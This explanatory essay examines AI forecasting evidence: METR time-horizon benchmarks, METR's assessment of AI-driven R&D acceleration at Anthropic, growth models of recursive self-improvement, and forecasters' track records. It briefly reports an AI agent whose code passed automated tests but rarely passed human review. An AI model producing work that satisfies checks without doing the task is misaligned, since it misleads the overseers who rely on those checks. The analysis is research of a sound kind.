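Nathan Witkin objects in his Transformer critique that METR's tasks are unrealistic. METR accepts much of this. Its tasks have clear instructions and need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new employee, rather than for someone who already knows the project. METR's original study found that AI did worse on messier tasks. In later work, AI performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result rather than using an automatic test.

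AI companies have a strong reason to improve fastest at tasks where a computer can immediately tell whether an attempt succeeded, because reinforcement learning works best on them. These tasks are also easy to turn into benchmarks, so progress on benchmarks may be a poor predictor of progress on other work. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, but those measures were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have accelerated as much on work that is harder to check.

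AI is also much worse in some other areas that METR can score. Kwa reports that horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, so if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, screen use would be only 19 to 24 months behind. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, which is some of the best evidence that its software results apply more widely, but the tasks it used in those fields also had definite answers.

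A time horizon may be useless for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos. Mertens and colleagues found the same for a broad range of office work. If AI is about as likely to fail at a ten-minute job as at a five-hour one, its time horizon is almost no guide to what it can do.

### Evidence from real work

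In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark results with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how AI performs in their own work. The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as estimated from benchmarks, was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times Google's.

Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. That implies real horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. He got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons, not from METR's measurements. METR's latest tests put the best public models at about 27 hours for 50% success, so their 80% horizon must be shorter, and his larger ratios are probably too high.

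The smaller ratios also warrant some caution. Employees may give AI jobs that are impossible or lack essential information, whereas METR mostly uses tasks that people have finished. Naam's figures leave out Anthropic, which could be well ahead of the other two. He discusses both objections and wants Anthropic to publish the same kind of data.

A large gap could still mean a short delay. If AI's horizon on real work stayed 33 times shorter than on the benchmark, it would be five doublings behind, or about 18 months at the current pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing. Four months at one company is not much data, but it is more relevant to how AI performs in ordinary jobs than another software benchmark would be.

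### Tests of judgement

METR has begun to test work that has no answer key. Its September evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 included an open-ended research project with a written report, and a test of conceptual reasoning (METR, 2026). In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score them. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks and said researchers need to do much more work of this kind.

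Designing an evaluation is similar to the work a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would have to do. It requires deciding what is worth measuring and guessing whether the results will be informative, and no program can immediately check these judgments. AI's failure to do this well is therefore stronger evidence against a SAR in 2027 than poor performance on visual tasks would be.

This is only one result, and a count of zero can't show a trend. Models' ideas might have improved from hopeless to nearly useful without METR's staff accepting any. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score. It would also help to know how many evaluations designed by human newcomers METR would have accepted. If it would have rejected nearly all of those too, the models may not be far behind the newcomers.

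### The result that would decide it

For software tasks with clear answers, the trend seems likely to continue. It has held since 2019, despite a change in the tasks used and much statistical criticism. By 2028, AI will therefore probably be able to complete some self-contained programming projects that would take a person a month. The trend doesn't show that AI will be able to choose a good research direction or run a department by then.

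METR or someone else could test this by giving successive models the same open-ended projects and asking experts to grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI produced them. If performance on these projects improved about as fast as it does on software, AI's weakness in judgement would delay general ability by only a year or two. If it improved much more slowly, the software trend would be a poor guide to most other work, and a forecast of decades would look more reasonable.

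METR's evaluation-design test could serve as a simple test of Narayanan's and Kokotajlo's views. If METR's researchers began choosing AI's designs as often as their human colleagues' designs, Narayanan would find it hard to maintain that AI is improving mostly at things a computer can check. Kokotajlo's view would also be hard to defend if software horizons grew another hundredfold, which would take two years at the current pace, and METR's staff still found none of AI's designs useful.

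An AI company may not need to wait for that result. A computer can score part of its research, such as work on training a model to a given standard more quickly. METR uses a contest of this kind, the NanoGPT Speedrun, in its testing. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models already usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested. A company could therefore use AI to do this part of its research much faster while people still chose the direction.

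## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October investigating whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cautiously concludes that it is, and is the main reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews with staff and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown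 calls* (2026), METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

### Twice as fast, with a wide margin

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate.

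The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4x |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1x, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9x. METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

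METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.4x may be the misleading figure.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz points out that a sceptic looking only at public models could see one big jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. On the other hand, Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, which makes later progress look faster by comparison, and its models are nearing the maximum score on many of the benchmarks.

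Neither METR's team nor Ryan Greenblatt had expected much acceleration, which also carries some weight. Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year.

### What caused it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

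Anthropic staff disagree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In both accounts, people still run the research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

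Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything non-public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could describe only the kinds of evidence removed, which included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also said that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is "hard to say exactly how much".

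That is a reasonable commercial motive, and METR was allowed to say where it relied on hidden evidence. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future, so outsiders have to trust both its technical judgement and its willingness to complain.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, the company meets the threshold if two things are true:

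- It observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- The cause is plausibly AI automating research, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than 2x. According to Brinsa, a confidential version of its report gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97x. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

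By early November, Anthropic had said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, read METR's report and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones.

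METR's estimate doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic has also met the threshold based on observed progress. The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped, while METR compared it with an average that included the slower period. Using the policy's faster baseline would give a smaller speed-up. The estimate is also too uncertain for a safety rule to sensibly depend on whether it is 1.97 or 2.

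### How twice as fast becomes "1.7x due to AI"

The 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues use depends on both of METR's central guesses. On their method, if progress is m times as fast as before and AI causes a share f of the acceleration, AI alone speeds progress up by

m^f.

A simpler method, which adds 80% of the extra speed to the old speed, gives 1.8x instead of 1.7x. The choice of method hardly affects the result, which depends much more on the two guesses.

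| Overall pace | If AI causes half of the acceleration | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.1x | 1.2x |
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 1.3x |
| 2x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 3x | 1.7x | 2.4x |

METR either found each of these overall rates in some analysis or would not have been surprised by it. A fair central estimate is 1.7x due to AI, but 1.2x is also plausible.

### Why staff must speed up by more than 1.7x

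Anthropic's models improve partly because it trains them with more chips and partly because its researchers find better algorithms. AI help with research directly affects only the algorithms, so algorithmic progress has to speed up by more than 1.7x for overall progress to speed up by 1.7x.

Cotra calls each improvement in algorithms a "compute multiplier", because it has the same effect as having more chips. Suppose that algorithms used to provide a share s of the growth in capability, on a logarithmic scale, and that chips keep growing at the old rate. To make overall progress m times as fast, algorithmic progress must speed up by a factor of

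1 + (m − 1) / s.

Doubling the overall rate of progress requires algorithms to improve three times as fast if they provided half the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. These results match Cotra's range of about 2.5x to 3x. An overall speed-up of 1.7x requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast in the first case and 2.05 times as fast in the second.

Researchers also need chips for their experiments. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which labour and experiment compute matter about equally. With the same chips, the rate of progress then grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work 2.4², or nearly six, times as fast to improve algorithms 2.4 times as fast.

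Cotra rounds the speed-up in algorithms to 2x to 3x and gets 4x to 9x for labour. She then raises this to about 10x because ideas get harder to find. Faster researchers use up the easy improvements sooner, so after several months they need more help than at the start to keep the same pace.

She uses 10x to mean that every researcher does ten days of thinking, reading and typing in each calendar day. A team of ten people would not achieve this, because they would have to coordinate and some jobs can't be split.

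### Do other estimates of uplift agree?

Cotra notes that 10x is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. When METR gave an AI agent a few of the same tasks, its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed human review, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

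Those tools are now badly out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggests, from newer data, that later tools do speed programmers up. But METR no longer trusts the trial's design, partly because people who expect a lot from AI are reluctant to work without it. So nobody knows how much to discount a self-reported 12x. The old trial shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, but it doesn't show that today's staff are making the same mistake.

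METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It said the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. It also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The amount of code engineers write is another possible measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, Kwa (2026) argued that the increase still implies researchers became more than twice as productive, if each line is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

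In a simple model where coding provides a share s of the value of research, and researchers can partly substitute more code for other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by 8^s. That is 2x if s is a third and 2.8x if it is a half. Narayanan's limit of 1.5x rests on the assumption that programmers still need the same amount of everything else for each line of code.

Outside estimates have been lower than those from Anthropic's staff. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post from early 2026, estimated that research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast as they would without AI. After Anthropic's staff reported a 4x productivity gain in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was very unlikely that the company would be just as happy if it had no AI but instead got four hours of work from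 each technical employee every hour.

| Estimate | Who or what it covers | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6x |
| Anthropic staff survey, April | Their own work | 4x |
| Kwa, July | Anthropic's researchers, from the amount of code | Over 2x |
| Kokotajlo, August | Programmers | 2x |
| Cotra, November | Anthropic's researchers, from METR's finding | About 10x |
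| Anthropic Slack polls, October | Their own work with the best internal model | 12x |

These figures measure somewhat different things, but it is hard to believe that uplift was 2x in August and 10x in October. Either Kokotajlo's figure was much too low, METR's central estimate is too high, or Cotra's model exaggerates how much faster researchers have to work. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the acceleration, her simple model implies an uplift of only 2x to 3x before the adjustment for harder ideas. That fits the outside estimates much better than her 10x does. The staff polls fit 10x better, but they are the weakest evidence in the table.

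### When acceleration compounds

A company can go twice as fast with AI's help and then stay at that speed, or the faster progress can produce better AI that makes it faster still. Economists can describe the difference with a standard growth equation. Let A be the quality of AI software and R the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here λ sets how much extra effort helps, β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and c is a constant. When all the researchers are human, R grows through hiring, and the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of R. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. To keep progress twice as fast, R has to grow twice as fast.

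Now suppose AI does the research, and R rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more effort, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. Growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if λ/β exceeds 1. The examples below assume that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| β | λ/β | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
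|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 13% less time than the last | 35 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same time | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 15% more time than the last | 121 months |

A ratio above 1 therefore guarantees that progress accelerates, but not that it becomes explosive within a year.

While people still do an essential part of the work, λ/β has to be higher for growth to speed up. If doubling the quality of AI raises research effort by only 50%, for example, λ/β has to exceed about 1.7. Full automation could therefore turn slowing growth into accelerating growth, which is one reason it matters so much in the forecasts.

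METR's finding is compatible with a ratio above or below 1. AI may be helping Anthropic more each month mainly because human researchers and bigger training runs keep improving it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a July note for METR by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, discusses whether the feedback could sustain itself, but we can't tell that from measuring today's speed.

### Whether a shortage of chips would prevent it

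Erdil and others expect a shortage of chips for experiments to stop AI from speeding up its own development. An engineer who sets up a test in an afternoon may still wait a week for the result. Those who disagree expect that better judgment about which experiments to run will produce more progress from each chip.

The size of any speed-up depends heavily on how well fast researchers can make up for scarce chips. The table compares three versions of a standard model in which labour and chips have equal weight and the number of chips stays fixed.

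| Researchers work faster by | Chips easy to make up for | Harder | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2x | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| 10x | 3.2x | 2.7x | 1.8x |
| 100x | 10x | 5.3x | 2.0x |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 16x | 2x |

The three columns assume what economists call an elasticity of substitution of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, respectively. Only the first, which is Cotra's square-root rule, puts no ceiling on the speedup. In the last column, researchers who work L times as fast produce 2L / (L + 1) times as much progress, so even infinitely fast researchers could only double it.

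If METR is right that algorithms at Anthropic are improving about 2.4 times as fast, the ceiling can't be 2x unless the company also gave its researchers many more chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. Its result is still some evidence against a very low ceiling, though it can't rule out a higher one. The three versions differ only by a factor of two when researchers work four to ten times as fast, and the gap becomes huge only at speeds that nobody has reached.

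AI agents that do research need chips to run. OpenAI's heaviest users run up as much as $23,000 a day in charges for coding agents, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. A company that replaced its staff with many thousands of agents would have to take chips from experiments or customers.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead for the next year. The analysis behind this is among the redacted parts. It is probably the most important thing outsiders can't see, because the case for 2027 depends much more on the absence of a bottleneck than on whether Anthropic is now going 1.7 or 2 times as fast.

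### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If researchers now do a year's worth of their old work in a month, the better models they build should soon let them do it in even less time, and so build the next models sooner. She considers METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years.

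She herself calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding. She also says that her 10x figure is very uncertain, that it could plausibly be substantially higher or lower, and that she has not seen the unredacted report.

Her argument that ideas get harder to find supports the extrapolation less than it first seems to. It implies that Anthropic's staff must be getting a great deal of help from AI today, but also that they will need ever more help just to stay at twice the old speed. If AI's contribution stopped growing, progress would slow again.

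The index can't yet show whether compounding has begun. It shows a slower rate before October 2025 and a faster one after, which is consistent with both a single lasting boost to Anthropic from AI and the early stage of an explosion. Telling them apart requires evidence that the faster rate is still rising. Anthropic's scores for unreleased models make a one-time jump less likely, but there are probably too few of them to show that the rate is still rising.

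AECI covers well-specified tasks. A company could double its pace of progress on these while its models remained poor at choosing what to research. METR's separate test of evaluation design suggests that models are still poor at this. Cotra's extrapolation could therefore be wrong even if the acceleration on the benchmarks compounds for a while.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

Two other companies have published figures about their own research, and neither shows a speed-up as large as Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

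Doubling in seven months is fast. But if agents did 46% of a researcher's work without taking any human time, and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would finish about 1.9 times as fast (1 / (1 − 0.46)), which is far short of 10x. The true speedup could be higher, because this calculation leaves out help on tasks that the agent doesn't finish and experiments that nobody would have run without AI. It could also be lower, because staff have to write instructions and check results, and they may not give agents their hardest tasks.

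In September OpenAI defined an "automated research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later its agents were failing at more than half of much shorter tasks when they worked alone. Both can be true only because "under human direction" covers a lot of help. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, and says people still set the priorities.

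Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one unusually good model to more compute and investment in the organisation. This is evidence that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without speeding up much, and a good reason to distrust counts of code as a measure of speed-up.

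In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant only that AI helps to build its successors. Overall progress can stay on its old trend even so, if AI's help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. He may also have been talking about newer models than the October report covered. An interview about a company's successes is weaker evidence than an index that shows no acceleration, but Google doesn't publish the index or the tests behind it in enough detail for anyone to compare them with AECI.

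So the three companies may be progressing at different rates, or they may be measuring different things. If only Anthropic has accelerated, something about how it uses AI matters more than the general ability of current models, and its rivals could presumably copy that. If all three are progressing at similar rates, at least one of the indexes is misleading.

### What the companies could publish

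It is well established that AI helps researchers at these companies with many of their tasks. Anthropic's scores on its own index have also risen faster since October 2025, though how much faster depends on the analysis. The claims that AI causes most of this acceleration and that nothing obvious will stop it rest on METR's reading of evidence the public can't see. METR says much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing all of it would help but might not end the argument.

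Some disclosures would help more than others.

| Question | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| Has Anthropic really sped up? | Scores for every company on the same tests, with the date when staff first used each model |
| Is AI the cause? | A trial that gives some teams the newest model and others last year's |
| Are chips the bottleneck? | How much compute goes to experiments and agents, and how much algorithms improve as a result |
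| Does the acceleration compound? | The same measurement every few months |

A trial that gave some teams last year's model would avoid the problem that ruined METR's trials, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would need to measure finished research rather than lines of code, and to run for months, since a team can feel productive for weeks while pursuing a bad idea. A company that believes its newest model multiplies its researchers' speed would expect to lose a lot of work by withholding it from some of them, but we would learn more from even a small trial than from another survey.

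Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is strongest for details of its algorithms, and weaker for year-old results or a single number such as the share of compute that goes to experiments. But if Cotra is right, old results would be of little use to governments, so officials would need to see current ones in confidence. Mowshowitz wants Congress to go further and subpoena the full report.

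The easiest useful step is for METR to repeat its measurement next spring. If Anthropic is then progressing three or four times as fast as it did before October 2025, without unusual growth in compute, that will be very strong evidence that AI's help is compounding. If the pace has fallen back towards the old rate, forecasters who moved their predictions to 2027 because of the November report should return to their earlier dates.

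## How reliable have AI forecasts been?

Many AI forecasters have repeatedly changed their predicted dates, and the best-known predictions in the history of AI were wrong by decades. In the past few years, though, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve.

### Predictions that came too early

In 1965 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1985 no machine could hold an ordinary conversation. Simon and Allen Newell had also predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 29 years later than they had predicted.

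In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years from the time of writing, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Twenty years is near enough to interest people and far enough away that forecasters will rarely have to answer for being wrong. If forecasters keep saying AI is twenty years away for half a century, we can't use their forecasts to learn when it will arrive.

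Some current forecasters don't fit this pattern. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030 in November 2020, and it stayed between 2027 and the end of 2030 over the next five years. The time left until his predicted date has therefore shrunk.

The AI Futures Project also defends earlier forecasters who based their dates on the brain's computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would reach human level by 2010, then moved the date to 2040. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since 1999, and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, has put the odds at 50% by 2028 since 2001. The project thinks this method has "a surprisingly good track record". That seems generous, since Moravec's first prediction was wrong and the other two dates haven't arrived. People who expect AGI soon are also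 likely to remember the old forecasts that now look close to their own.

Prominent people still make bold predictions that fail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions. By August it had settled five, and four had missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on AI making radiologists obsolete by 2021
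- Elon Musk on AI being smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

We can't infer a general success rate from five predictions chosen for their boldness. Amodei's prediction also looks more early than foolish, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

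### Olympiad gold and other surprises

The one prediction on the site that came true was that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Most forecasters had thought this very unlikely, but AI systems reached the gold standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI and other threats to humanity. The table shows the probability each group gave to the Olympiad result and to the scores AI achieved on three well-known benchmarks.

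| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One way to compare the groups is to divide the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters'. For the olympiad this gives 3.7, so that result alone favours the experts' view of AI by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the results are independent. They clearly aren't, because a general speed-up in language model progress would have raised all four. Counted as a single piece of evidence of average strength, they favour the experts' view by closer to 3 to 1.

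The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured. So a general habit of underestimating new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

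Across the 38 questions that had resolved, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute points out that many questions suited such rules because they concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Still, the result is a reason to be suspicious of anyone who rejects a steady trend on intuition alone.

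Forecasters had shown the same bias in a smaller series of contests. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked people to predict benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but those of superforecasters were still too low.

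### The survey for 2025

Forecasters did better on 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* graded forecasts from 421 people, most of whom came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts.

| Question | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
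| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on several benchmarks, but they predicted about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. The underestimate of revenue is more surprising, because the group was unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

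Forecasters who expected AGI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. One good reason, which Epoch AI gives, is that someone can have a long timeline without expecting slow progress on benchmarks if they think benchmarks reveal little about the rest of what AGI would have to do. Lifland and Erdil disagree about how much benchmarks reveal, so even a decade of accurate benchmark forecasts from both wouldn't show which one is right about AGI.

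The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar problem with forecasts of catastrophe. It had hoped to use forecasters' short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run fears to trust, but the correlations between the two were all close to zero.

### A forecast withdrawn after seven weeks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have a time horizon of 24 hours on METR's software tasks. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend pointed to slightly less than 20 hours, and she went a little higher because growth seemed to be speeding up.

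By 5 March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR had put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, so AI needed only one more doubling in ten months to reach her median. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but the model had also solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

With less than a month to go, her first forecast looks better than its replacement. In November, METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. This comparison is partly unfair to her because METR had switched to new and harder tasks. A horizon that started at 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months would have reached roughly 70 hours by November, so the two sets of tasks probably give different figures for the same model. Unreleased models may also be further ahead. But even with inside knowledge of the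 test, she changed her median by a factor of more than four in seven weeks, and it is not yet clear whether the change made her forecast more accurate.

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, have also been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt moved his forecast later because he had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 was quite plausible and hadn't seen it. The next year, Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that AI's time horizon on easily checked software tasks was around 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, when its author had expected about four times.

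### Four revisions in a year

The AI Futures Project is the easiest team to study because it publishes and explains its revisions. These are its median forecasts for an Automated Coder (AC), followed by its November forecast for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Corrections to the model |
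| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress in coding |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods using uplift and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR in 2027 | SAR in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In December 2025 the team's model moved the end of human coding three to five years later. The AI Futures Project said that improvements to the model had changed its view more than new evidence had. It broke down the five-year version of the shift roughly as follows:

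- Two years came from giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it fully automates coding.
- One year came from slower expected growth in chips and staff.
- One year came from including the chips that experiments need.
- One year came from updated estimates of other inputs, mostly for time horizons.

Part of the two-year item was a bug. The old model had also assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress would stay twice as fast forever, which ignored that ideas become harder to find. The team was right to fix this, but the repaired model then greatly underestimated how much AI seemed to be speeding up research at Anthropic. If METR's estimate is right, the repaired model was further from the truth than the old one on the quantity that mattered most.

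The April revision followed better news about coding. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time for METR's horizon from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change of opinion about the target removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which is roughly a third of his whole shift.

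In August the dates moved earlier again, and Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" because their modelling and evidence had improved. Kokotajlo was also more confident because three forecasting methods agreed. Less than three months later, they learned of a speed-up that even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance, so the agreement in August had been a poor guide to how wrong the model could be.

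### Grading *AI 2027*

The team has also checked its best-known scenario, AI 2027, against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary update in July raised this to 75%, and the August estimate was 70–90%.

These figures depend a good deal on how the graders average. In February, averaging by category gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. The parts also varied widely:

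- The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025. The scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%, so AI made about a fifth of the expected gain.
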